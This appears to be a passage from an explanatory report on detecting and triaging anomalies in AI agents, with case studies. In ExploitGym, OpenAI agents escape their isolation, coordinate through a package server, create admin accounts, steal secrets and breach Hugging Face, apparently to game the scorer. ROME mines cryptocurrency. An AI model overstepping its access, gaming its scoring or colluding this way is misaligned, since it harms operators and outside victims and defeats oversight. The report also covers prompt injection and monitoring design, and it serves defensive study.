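A guide to the method, *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, calls an anomaly at all three levels "statistically near-impossible by chance". That would follow only if the three scores were independent, but a single cause can easily raise them all. If an employee asks an agent to check every customer record before an audit, the session will be unusual for the employee, the agent and perhaps the whole organisation, even though nothing is wrong.

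Even weak dependence between two detectors removes most of the benefit of requiring both to flag an event. Suppose each detector flags 1% of harmless events. If they are independent, both flag the same harmless event about once in 10,000. If their correlation is 0.1, both flag it about once in 900 (0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0099 = 0.00109).

Combining signals can improve detection greatly when they carry different information. Roelofs and colleagues (2024) combined weak alerts from a company with more than 50,000 employees and detected all 592 attacks in the data with two false positives. As in any such test, the total included only attacks that somebody had already identified.

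A rule that raises an alert only when activity exceeds all three baselines will miss some real incidents. For example, a hijacked agent that copies a few customer records may look odd for that agent but normal for its user and organisation. The rule would miss this, and a combined score might too.

### A cheap filter before an expensive one

Suppose Axelsson's installation has a statistical filter followed by a language model, as in Google Cloud's design. Each catches 90% of intrusions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events, and their errors are independent. The filter passes about 1,000 harmless events a day and, on average, 1.8 of the two intrusions. The model then passes about 10 harmless events and 1.6 intrusions. Precision rises from 0.2% to 14%, and the model reads only 1% of the day's events. The share of intrusions detected falls from 90% to 81%.

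Now suppose that approved security scans cause half of the filter's 1,000 false alerts and that neither the filter nor the model has the list of approved scans. The model flags the scans for the same reason the filter did and sends all 500 to the team. It still removes 99% of the other 500, leaving 5. The team receives about 505 false alerts a day instead of 10, and precision is 0.3%, hardly better than with the filter alone. Each stage still has a false-positive rate of about 1% when tested by itself on all events, so separate tests would not reveal the problem.

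Operators let either of two detectors raise an alert to reduce misses, but this also works less well when the detectors share a blind spot. Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their misses were independent. But if both use a log that leaves out prompts, and the missed attacks are visible only in the prompts, the pair will miss the same 10% as either one alone. Giving one detector a different source of evidence would help more than improving both on the same log.

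Filters work on alerts after a detector has produced them. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) repeats the criticism that such methods are "end of pipe" solutions, because they take a large number of alerts as given. If one badly written rule causes most of those alerts, correcting the rule takes less work than training a model to discard them, and it avoids adding a component that might also discard real alerts.

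### Grouping alerts and waiting for repetition

Grouping turns many related alerts into one. If an agent tries 200 addresses in a minute, an analyst would rather see one alert about the agent than 200 about the addresses. This leaves less to read without discarding any event, but the summary may omit details that matter later.

The supercomputing centre's system recorded a scan of many machines as a single alert, without listing the machines. Yang and colleagues could identify the targets for only 52% of the alerts about attempted attacks. To find more, they matched each alert with the centre's much larger log of network connections by date, source address and port. That raised the number of known targets from about 18,000 to 69,000. The centre deletes the connection log after two years, so the method works only for recent alerts. Grouping events into one alert also discarded their individual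 times, which an analyst would need to test for coordination.

Another remedy is to wait and see whether the signal recurs. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats this as a decision problem and derives how long a team should wait before acting on a signal. In simulations, a simplified version of the waiting policy performed better than both acting after a fixed number of signals (an "m-strike" policy) and a policy based on Bayes' rule alone.

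Repetition is good evidence against a chance event. If a harmless agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an alert each day and the days are independent, the chance of alerts on two given days is one in a million. Recurrence also led the Alibaba team to consider explanations other than an ordinary security fault. But harmless causes often repeat too. A scheduled job that sets off an alert on Monday will probably set one off on Tuesday, so repetition is much weaker evidence against a bug or a routine task.

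Waiting also gives a real attacker time. The three successful attacks after 2020 that Yang and colleagues examined most closely each lasted one day, so a rule that waited for a second day of alerts would have missed all three. In one, the attacker entered through a badly configured database at 3:42 in the morning and began downloading files two minutes later.

With ranking, analysts don't need a fixed rule about what to discard. Yang and colleagues scored each machine daily, giving higher scores to machines that set off rare types of alert and still higher scores to those that set off several rare types together. All three attacks ranked among the most extreme cases. Three attacks are too few to estimate how many others the score would miss. Still, an analyst who can read only 50 alerts a day does better to start with the rarest combinations than with the oldest alerts.

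### What thirty alerts a day leave unknown

Salesforce's detector raises fewer than 30 alerts a day, so it must raise fewer than 30 false alerts a day. But the count doesn't show how many real problems the detector missed. Suppose three of one day's alerts are real. Analysts would receive the same alerts whether the platform had three real problems that day and the detector found them all, or had 300 and the detector missed 99% of them.

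An operator can also choose how many alerts it gets by moving the threshold. According to *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, the team ran simulations and tuned the detector to produce the volume of alerts it wanted, so the count partly reflects how much work the analysts could take on. The detector scores whole sessions, which may contain many prompts, so the ratio of 60,000 prompts to one alert makes it look more selective than it is. At the time of the talk, the team was still building a way to record whether each alert had been correct. It planned to have testers carry out attacks in a controlled environment before it allowed the system to shut agents down automatically.

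Activity that a detector doesn't flag is probably harmless, but mainly because real problems are rare. In Axelsson's example, a detector that never raised an alert would classify 99.998% of events correctly. The fact that nearly all unflagged activity is harmless therefore does not show that the detector works.

Operators have to measure misses separately. They can plant known problems and count how many the detector finds, though this covers only the kinds of problem they thought of. They can also read a random sample of unflagged activity. But if they find no bad prompts in a sample of 3,000, the rule of thumb for events not yet seen implies that a platform with 1.8 million prompts a day could still have up to about 1,800 bad ones a day. A search of stored records, such as Anthropic's scan of production transcripts, can cover far more than a small team can read.

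Four of the 11 successful attacks on the supercomputing centre set off no relevant network alert, even though the system was producing tens of thousands of alerts on most days. Account owners or users noticed two of these attacks, and other tools or outside contacts revealed the other two. The missed attackers had mostly been quiet. Some stole a few documents or passwords, and one sent a small number of fraudulent emails.

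Missing records can hide problems from any detector. In the talk *When AI Agents Go Rogue*, Huang (2026) listed "crucial data gaps" among the obstacles to monitoring agents fully. The talk described a related trial that profiled agents with more than 30 measurements.

### How analysts handle the volume

The supercomputing centre's nine-person security team received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day. At five minutes an alert, nine people working eight hours each could read 864 a day. From 2020, the centre let a program block some sources automatically. People still did most of the work after an attack, which took 53 days on average, and 65% of successful attacks needed more than one analyst.

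Axelsson had to guess how many false alerts a person would tolerate, because nobody had run the experiment in computer security. Research on the operators of power stations, mills and ships suggested that most would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false. Security teams now work with a much higher share of false alerts than that, but Alahmadi and colleagues describe checking alerts by hand as tedious work that can lead to burnout and then to desensitisation, in which analysts stop reacting to alerts. This alert fatigue means that large numbers of false alerts can also cause misses, because analysts may dismiss a real alert that looks like the hundreds they have already dismissed.

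Incentives can also increase the number of false alerts. Interviewees who worked for firms that monitor other companies' networks said that analysts there pass on almost anything suspicious because they fear fines or looking incompetent. New detectors also produce excess alerts. Salesforce's team expects about 14 days of them for each new agent while its baseline forms, and advises security teams to plan for this so that analysts don't lose trust in the system early on.

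Some companies now use AI to review alerts first. Levi, in *How Salesforce Built an AI Security Agent for Autonomous Threat Triage*, describes a separate system that reviews several hundred security alerts a day, collects the relevant logs and passes uncertain cases to people. On past cases it agreed with human analysts about 95% of the time. The base rate affects this figure too. If 97% of the alerts were false, a program that dismissed every alert would agree with accurate analysts 97% of the time. The share of real attacks that the system passed on to people would be a more useful figure.

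Analysts can also be wrong, so agreement with them does not prove that a verdict is correct. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested 12 full-time analysts on six cases from their own security centre, based on more than 30,000 logged events. The analysts had to decide whether each alert was real and explain why. They made the right decision 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither experience nor confidence predicted who would explain the cases correctly. Some analysts said they lacked information, even though they had all the necessary tools. The study covered one centre and a few cases, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

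Misidentifying the cause of a false alert can create problems even when the analyst is right to dismiss it. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher argues that researchers should analyse false positives as deeply as real detections because there are so many of them. The same applies to operators that want fewer false positives. If an analyst correctly dismisses an alert about an approved scan but blames a network fault, the team may suppress alerts about network faults. The scan will set off the same alert the following week, and the new rule may hide a real problem.

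## How alerts are triaged, and how the Hugging Face intrusion was traced

A security team that can investigate only a small share of its alerts has to choose which to read first. In this process, called triage, analysts or their software group alerts that may belong to one event and give each group a severity. They then decide whether to page the person on duty, at any hour, and whether to stop the affected system while they investigate.

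An alert's severity should reflect how likely the problem is to be real and how much harm it could do, and analysts have to reassess it after grouping alerts. Suppose an intruder controls one account in 100,000, and some odd event is ten times as likely in that account as in a healthy one. After one such event, the odds that an account is compromised are only about 1 to 10,000, but after five independent events they are about even. Software that gives a group the severity of its highest-rated alert would still rate the five events low.

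Operators need less certainty to stop a system than to name a cause, because they can restart a paused test the next day but can't take back leaked data.

### Language models as first readers

Several companies now use language models for part of their alert triage. At the software company Databricks, fixed rules first dismiss alerts that match known harmless activity, such as a trusted service account doing its usual work. These rules settle 30% to 95% of alerts, depending on the source, without calling a model. Software then adds context to the remaining low-severity alerts, such as whether attackers have recently used an internet address, and passes each to a specialised AI agent for review.

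Elastic tried a similar arrangement for seven days with a noisy rule that flags file downloads on its own cloud machines. Fixed filters removed known-good hosts, leaving three destinations. A language model assessed these, and none led to an alert that an analyst had to open. The trial shows how much work the arrangement saves, but it did not measure how many attacks would be missed.

Rules that dismiss alerts about trusted accounts and reputable hosts will also miss an intruder who uses stolen credentials and popular websites. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, used both. According to a summary by the IT company noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents communicated entirely through reputable public services, so their traffic set off no reputation-based alarms.

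### Four signals at OpenAI

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal server that supplied software packages, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, and OpenAI did not realise this until 20 July. OpenAI staff had noticed related activity three times before the break-in.

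The earliest of these signals came around 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board made up of notes that agents had left on the package server. The agent was also using some internet access that the rules did not allow. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run had left a note on the server on 12 May, asking for a file it needed and could not find. Other agents found such notes and began to leave their own. The report doesn't explain what the team concluded or whom it told.

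The team had seen one agent, but a message board implies that other agents are reading it. Listing every agent that had written or read a note would have shown how far the practice had spread. The team could not have made this list from the server's log alone, because many workloads shared one credential. They would also have had to search the transcripts.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks many network ports to see which services respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run. They also found that the run's agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

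This reading was understandable, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe things. But each agent had its own target program, and OpenAI had not given the agents the package server as a target or as a way to communicate. Comparing the activity with what the test allowed would have been enough to justify a pause. Checking the server's user accounts would also have revealed two that agents had created using administrator rights they obtained the evening before.

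The run continued, and late on 4 July the agents' heavy use made the package server unavailable. Responders investigated after an alert on 5 July and found an unauthorised user, unauthorised file stores and changed settings. They correctly concluded that someone had gained administrator-level access to the server. OpenAI took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked credentials and rebuilt it with the known weaknesses blocked. It also reported the main vulnerability to JFrog, which makes the software. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

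The repair was quick and thorough, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for a way out. They reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, and had a new message board that afternoon.

OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or what the agents' messages meant. Yet responders had identified the board eight days earlier. If somebody had grouped the alerts of 27 June and 5 July with the observation from May, the leaders would have seen agents cooperating through the same kind of server over nearly six weeks. They might then have asked whether the agents would try again, as well as which vulnerability to fix.

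Sorting the messages by task could also have helped. OpenAI later found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Impossible tasks were therefore a common cause of the agents' search for other routes, and rebuilding a server did not remove that cause.

The full investigation began with an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when the monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests from accounts associated with the package server. Responders again traced the activity to ExploitGym, but this time they stopped the test, starting at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained control of more of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

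At first the responders saw no connection with Hugging Face, which had announced its intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI had already contacted the company, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's technical report dates this contact to 17 July, while Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates it to 16 July. Hugging Face's announcement described autonomous agents that seemed to run on security-research software. Comparing that description with the alerts of June and early July would have given OpenAI reason to check its own agents several days sooner.

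These missed connections are easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but it doesn't say how many other alerts its staff handled in those weeks, so outsiders can't judge how much these four stood out.

### The alert that paged nobody

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in its security records, and it reported on 16 July that correlating those signals had revealed the intrusion. But Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem for the Cloud Security Alliance, explains on the website of the training institute SANS that the early reconnaissance appeared as low-confidence probes, each below the threshold for escalation.

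Accounts differ slightly on whether the system then connected the signals. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* states that it did, but that it never escalated the alert to the staff on duty. noze agrees that the severity was too low but reports that the system did not connect the signals while the attack was running. Both could be right if the system connected them late. Evron's *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team*, a set of notes from a talk the team gave, also records that alerts fired at the wrong level of criticality.

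These accounts are second-hand, but they fit the remedy Hugging Face announced, which was to change its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. 11 July was a Saturday, and by noze's daily counts, about two-thirds of the agents' recovered actions took place that weekend. According to OpenAI's report, the agents went from first executing code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in under 13 hours, so an analyst who found the alert on Monday morning would have been too late to prevent it.

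The agents' behaviour may also have made the intrusion look less serious than it was. Fortune (2026) reported that most of their actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told the magazine that the agents ran every destructive cloud command only as a simulation. A severity rating based on damage would therefore have stayed low, while one based on the access the agents had gained would have risen within hours.

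### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

At the time of the 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not whose it was or which model powered it. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

Hugging Face had also begun to reconstruct the intrusion, and on 27 July it published the result, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The agents had taken over a test environment hosted by an outside provider and worked from there, so the best record of many of these actions was on a machine that belonged to neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that environment. Its analysts matched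 them to individual commands and then to the company's own platform logs.

The analysts used AI agents to read the material, which Hugging Face estimates took hours instead of days. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house.

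Much of the evidence was hard to interpret. The agents had encoded their data, and noze reports that reproducing their encoding key revealed four times as many stolen secrets as a simple search of the logs. Evron says the agents also left large amounts of invented output, which takes defenders time to check. According to Lee, scattered code from the benchmark was indistinguishable from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence, so Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

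The figure of 17,600 covers the actions that Hugging Face could recover, grouped into about 6,280 clusters of related activity. The true total may be higher, since the company also wrote of "tens of thousands of automated actions". Its logs were also unreliable for working out how many agents were involved. The summary of 27 July refers throughout to "the agent", whereas METR, with access to transcripts, counted about 700. Hugging Face's and OpenAI's timelines still disagree about when agents first ran commands in the outside test environment. The time is 04:01 UTC on 9 July in noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline and 08:30 in OpenAI's.

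The transcripts also changed the explanation of the agents' likely motive. Hugging Face inferred from the commands and the files taken that the agents wanted the test's solutions, and OpenAI's report gives a similar explanation. METR found that many of the agents could already produce passing answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that it would accept their answers. The commands could look the same in either case, so platform logs alone probably would not have shown which motive was correct.

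### How the two investigations met

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders were examining files from an account at an outside storage service, which the agents had used as a staging area, when they found Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two in response to an intrusion into its own systems. Hugging Face then reported two more matches.

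| Identifier | In OpenAI's investigation | In Hugging Face's investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face credentials | Among the files that agents had stored outside | Two already replaced after the intrusion |
| Hostname of a package server | OpenAI's own internal server | Present in the evidence of the intrusion |
| Account at an outside storage service | The agents' staging area | Present in the evidence of the intrusion |

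Several matching rare identifiers are much stronger evidence than one. Suppose an OpenAI analyst had thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the two incidents were the same. Suppose also that each identifier had a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in both investigations if the incidents were unrelated, and was almost certain to appear in both if they were the same. Each independent match multiplies the odds by about 100. One match raises the probability to about 9%, two to 91%, and three to 99.9%.

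The calculation depends on the identifiers being rare, since finding a popular file-sharing site in both sets of logs would barely change the odds. The matches must also be independent, which is less certain here. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials and the storage account's password in public places where an unrelated intruder could have found them too. If one leak could explain both of those matches, they should count as one, and the probability falls back to 91%.

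The hostname is stronger evidence because it belonged to a server inside OpenAI's research environment, and an unrelated intruder would have had little reason to have it. It also pointed to a particular company, while the credentials and the storage account could show only that both investigations concerned the same event.

Neither company could have confirmed the link with what it had that day. Hugging Face had the hostname, but its evidence was full of invented text, and only the server's owner could confirm what the hostname referred to. Evron's notes mention benchmark strings throughout the traces, but these would have suggested a test without showing who was running it. OpenAI had the stolen credentials, but couldn't tell from them whether anyone had used them in a break-in until Hugging Face replied.

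OpenAI could probably have traced the attack to its agents eventually, since its own transcripts recorded it. But it had launched tens of thousands of agents and would have needed a reason to search their runs for Hugging Face. Hugging Face helped provide that reason by publishing an account of the intrusion before it knew who was behind it. OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July.

### "It is only a test"

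Responders traced both the port sweep of 27 June and the identity alert of 19 July to the same evaluation. In June, that explanation helped close the matter. It was correct about the source of the activity, but an evaluation can still exceed its limits.

The activity was more dangerous in this case because it was part of a test. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure the most its models could do. It later found that running the models with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold.

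A list of approved scans helps cut false positives, but this incident shows that it should state which machines the agents may contact, which accounts they may use and whether they may communicate. If it gives only the name of the test, an analyst or a filter will dismiss everything the test does. With those limits listed, the port sweep can pass as expected, while the message board and the new administrator accounts still raise an alert. Activity outside the limits should get the same severity as activity from an unknown source, at least until somebody has examined it.

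### OpenAI's changes to monitoring

OpenAI is expanding its automated monitoring of agents' chains of thought and actions, aiming to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and the most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. If the paged staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

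This reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it. Under the new rule, the responders would have had to show that the alert was false to keep it running. They could not have done so, because they had already confirmed that agents were using the package server in ways OpenAI had not intended.

OpenAI states that its current monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since METR found that the agents were often very explicit in their reasoning. But OpenAI made this judgement after it knew what to look for, and it gives no false-positive rate. If severe alerts are frequent and hard to rule out, the 30-minute rule will interrupt a lot of ordinary research, and staff may come under pressure to dismiss alerts quickly. The alert in June did reach responders, so a page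 by itself would have changed little then.

OpenAI's plan includes an escalation procedure specifically for AI misbehaviour. Unauthorised coordination between agents, among other things, will trigger it, and it will specify who may pause a system. This addresses the problem that some responders knew about the message board but leaders did not.

OpenAI also plans to set tripwires, and Lee recommends them widely. These include fake credentials and servers that no legitimate program has reason to use. Almost any contact with one is suspicious, so false positives are rare, even when real intrusions are rarer still. An agent trying whatever credentials it finds is also likely to try a fake one, because agents can't easily tell fakes from real ones.

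### What outsiders could check

Only OpenAI's own account covers how its staff handled the four signals. METR and Redwood examined the agents' behaviour. Their scope excluded OpenAI's investigation process, its planned remedies, the earlier incidents in training, and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which set off the alert of 19 July. OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not verify it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that the report includes essentially none of the employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, readers cannot tell whether the on-call staff of 27 June lacked information, authority or a clear rule.

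*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) criticises the outside investigation as too small and too dependent on OpenAI. Three researchers had six days and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. They had no access to the unreleased model that powered 95% of the agents, and the OpenAI model they used for much of their reading had taken part in the attack. They received a fuller dataset only on their last visit, and Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote that it greatly changed their understanding of what had happened.

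The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, and they reported that OpenAI had made no other redactions important to their conclusions beyond those they noted. Their work also corrected the account of the likely motive and revealed how many agents were involved, which Hugging Face could not have done from its own logs. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner.

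## Telling an attack from a bug and from autonomous behaviour

An attack, a bug and an agent's own choice can leave the same log entries, and a single event can involve all three. Suppose a company's coding agent sends a customer list to an outside address. An attacker had planted the instruction in a document the agent read, the agent followed it although its operator had told it to ignore such requests, and a badly configured firewall let the list out. Analysts could call this an attack, a bug or autonomous behaviour, and there would be evidence for each.

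The label can also depend on whose systems the analyst monitors. Hugging Face reported the intrusion into its systems to law enforcement, as companies do after a break-in, while for OpenAI the same event was misbehaviour by its own agents.

### What made it possible, and what chose it

Analysts can avoid much of this confusion by asking separately what made the event possible and what determined the action. An event usually becomes possible through an opening such as a broad permission, a stolen password or a software flaw. The action may come from a program's fixed code, a person, a model, or a person working through a model.

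| Event | What made it possible | What chose the action |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty backup script sends the customer list every night | An open firewall | The script's fixed code |
| An intruder logs in and downloads the list | A stolen password | The intruder |
| An agent sends the list because a document tells it to | An open firewall | The document's author, through the model |
| An agent sends the list with no instruction to do so | An open firewall | The model |

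Three of these four events require the same open firewall, so an analyst who finds it open can't tell from that alone which of the three happened. Closing it would stop all three but would not remove whatever initiated the action, just as the agents remained after OpenAI rebuilt its package server.

An agent that obeys instructions in a document is a mixed case. It counts as an attack if the document's author was hostile, but the operator also has a model that follows strangers' instructions, and removing one document will not change that. Attackers can put such text in many places. To train ROME to resist it, the Alibaba team planted hostile material in prompts, in the files and software packages of code repositories, and in tool descriptions. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that both their owners and other people could reach by email and Discord.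 Their methods included impersonation and planting text in outside material or in an agent's memory. Text in memory is especially hard for an analyst to deal with because the agent may act on it in a later session whose own inputs look harmless.

Some documents influence an agent even though their writers meant no harm. For example, an agent may follow a project's installation guide and download a program even though its operator forbids downloads. Nobody attacked the operator, so the analyst should look at why the model followed the guide instead of the operator's rule.

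### Six kinds of evidence

No single clue identifies the cause, but each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern.

| Evidence | Bug | Attack | Autonomous behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Begins soon after a deployment or a change of settings | Follows an unfamiliar login or the arrival of hostile text | Coincides with the agent's tool calls |
| Relation to the agent's task | None, or a repeated or garbled step of the task | Benefits an outsider | Often helps with the task or its score, by a route the operator did not allow |
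| Traffic to outside computers | Usually none, or failed requests to familiar addresses | Regular contact with a computer that gives orders | No outside computer giving orders |
| What the agent read | Nothing relevant | Instructions to take the action, if the attacker hijacked an agent | No instructions to take it |
| Recurrence in separate runs | In every run that uses the faulty part | In runs that share a stolen account or a hostile document | In some runs of one model, even with different machines and documents |
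| Stopping one component | Ends when the operator reverses the change | Ends when the operator removes the attacker's access or text | Ends when the agent stops, but may continue by another route if the operator blocks only one tool |

Timing is usually the earliest evidence an analyst has, and it's easy to overrate. If an operator makes 12 changes a day at random times, about 40% of unrelated events will begin within an hour after a change. An agent that spends 90% of its time running tools will be running one during 90% of unrelated events. Before treating a match in timing as evidence, the analyst needs to know how often chance would produce it, and can estimate this with a shuffling test.

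An analyst cannot judge whether an action served the agent's task without knowing what the agent was trying to achieve. According to METR, many agents in the Hugging Face intrusion were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so their searches would have looked pointless to someone who assumed they were looking for the answers. An attacker can also word a planted instruction so that it seems to help with the task, and some autonomous behaviour has no visible use.

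Contact with an unfamiliar outside computer suggests an attacker's control channel, but agents also connect to outside services on their own, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. The absence of such contact is weak evidence against an attack, because a planted document can contain every instruction the agent needs.

Finding a planted instruction is strong evidence of an attack if the agent then acted as instructed. But agents read a lot, and some hostile text has no effect on them. The analyst should check that the agent read the text before it acted, and that the action matches the instruction in its details, such as the address the agent sent a file to. If the log omits documents and tool results, finding no planted text is only weak evidence against an attack.

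Recurring behaviour is easiest to trace to its source when the runs differ. Ten runs that all open the same repository could all have read the same hostile file or used the same faulty package. If the behaviour appears in runs with different repositories, tools and machines but the same model version, the model is the more likely source. A behaviour that appears only once could still come from the model, because its outputs are partly random. Rerunning the model on the saved inputs can give better evidence than waiting for another case.

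Stopping a component tests whether it causes the anomaly, but the result is misleading when the operator changes several things at once. If a team installs an update, replaces its passwords and restarts its agents within ten minutes, and the odd traffic stops, any of the three changes could be the reason. The traffic may also have stopped by itself, so the team should check whether it returns when they restore the component in an isolated copy of the system.

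### What the ROME logs established

The Alibaba team had good evidence on timing and recurrence. It published a technical report on the incident in December 2025 and revised it in January 2026. ROME is a fairly small model with 30 billion parameters, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*.

After matching the firewall alerts with episodes of tool use, the team read the model's logs for those episodes. *Let It Flow* reports that the agent itself had started the tool calls and run the code that led to the traffic. The agent had also opened a connection to an outside computer, which could have given someone remote access, and had diverted processors from training to cryptocurrency mining. The task prompts contained no instructions to do any of this, and the tasks did not require it.

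These findings count heavily against the team's two original explanations in their simple forms. A misconfigured network control can let mining traffic out, but it does not start a mining program. An intruder working separately from the agent would have had no reason to act only during its tool calls. However, a misconfiguration probably did make the event possible, because the training machines could reach an outside address.

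It is less certain whether the agent itself chose the action. The team mentions the task prompts but does not say whether anyone searched the repositories, packages and tool results that the agent had read. An agent that installs a compromised package during ordinary work can start a hidden mining program without choosing to mine. The traffic would then coincide with its tool calls in every run that used the package. The team's statement that the agent took the relevant steps "proactively" is evidence against this, but the team quotes no commands that would let a reader check it. The team also does not give the number of episodes, or how often the agent was calling tools when no alert occurred.

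Mining programs normally need an account to pay. The owner of that account could have been one of the best clues, but the report does not say whose it was. A known criminal group's account would point to an attack, and an employee's account would suggest that a person had used the machines for private profit. If the agent had created a new account during the run, autonomous behaviour would be much more likely.

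Sceptical readers have suggested that an outside attacker hijacked the agent or that an employee was mining. Others reply that a competent team reading the logs would have noticed either. That is reasonable but not conclusive, because hostile text can be in a file that nobody thinks to open, and no outside investigator has published a check of the logs.

It is also not certain which model was responsible. The account never names ROME as the agent. It appears in a section on assembling training data and starts with the team producing example runs, which it did with several models. Elsewhere, the report lists Claude and a much larger Alibaba model among the "teacher" models that generated training examples. But the account also mentions reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and that would fit ROME. An analyst needs to know which model acted before deciding whether to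 retrain it.

Even if ROME chose to mine, its reason is unknown. The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of reinforcement learning, which could mean that mining was an accidental by-product or that ROME wanted resources for some further purpose. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* says that ROME did not consciously decide to mine and describes mining as a way to reach a high score, though the team's account contains no evidence that mining improved a score. The article also suggests that the training data may have included material on mining, in which case ROME could have been repeating a familiar pattern.

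Much of the coverage went further than the evidence. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) said that the agent "went rogue", and noted that the team and Alibaba had not immediately responded to questions. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the event with "convergent instrumental goals", the theory that AIs with very different aims would all seek such things as money and computing power. An AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), states as fact that ROME acted autonomously. Its explanation for listing the event cites an unrelated wrongful-death lawsuit about a chatbot. The Axios article had mentioned such a suit in passing. All three depend on the team's one account, so an analyst should not count them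 as separate confirmation.

### Comparing explanations with numbers

Bayes' rule can compare several explanations as well as separate real alerts from false ones:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / Σ P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ)

Here P(H), the prior, is the probability of explanation H before the analyst sees evidence E. P(E | H), the likelihood, is the probability of seeing that evidence if H is true. The sum is over all the explanations.

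In this invented example, 90% of unexplained bursts of traffic in a fleet come from bugs, 9% from attacks and 1% from autonomous behaviour. An analyst finds that one burst coincides with an agent's tool calls in several runs. The analyst blocks the tool that runs code, and the traffic stops.

| | Bug | Attack | Autonomous behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Likelihood of the timing match | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
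| Prior × likelihood | 0.018 | 0.0045 | 0.009 |
| Probability after the timing match | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Likelihood that blocking the tool stops the traffic | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Probability after both, if the clues are independent | 11% | 5% | 84% |

The timing match is 45 times as likely under autonomous behaviour as under a bug, but a bug is still the most likely explanation because bugs were 90 times as common as autonomous behaviour to begin with. The blocked tool then appears to settle which explanation is correct.

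But the two clues are strongly dependent. If the traffic appears only while the agent runs code, it will stop when the agent can no longer run code, whatever the cause. Given the timing match, the probability that blocking the tool stops the traffic might be 0.9 for a bug, 0.9 for an attack and 0.95 for autonomous behaviour. The updated probabilities are then 56% for a bug, 14% for an attack and 30% for autonomous behaviour, almost the same as before the test. Treating the clues as independent would have raised the probability of autonomous behaviour from 30% to 84%.

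The priors matter as much. The next table uses the original likelihoods, with the clues treated as independent, and lists the probabilities of a bug, an attack and autonomous behaviour, in that order.

| Priors | After the timing match | After both clues |
|---|---|---|
| 99%, 0.9%, 0.1% | 94%, 2%, 4% | 56%, 3%, 41% |
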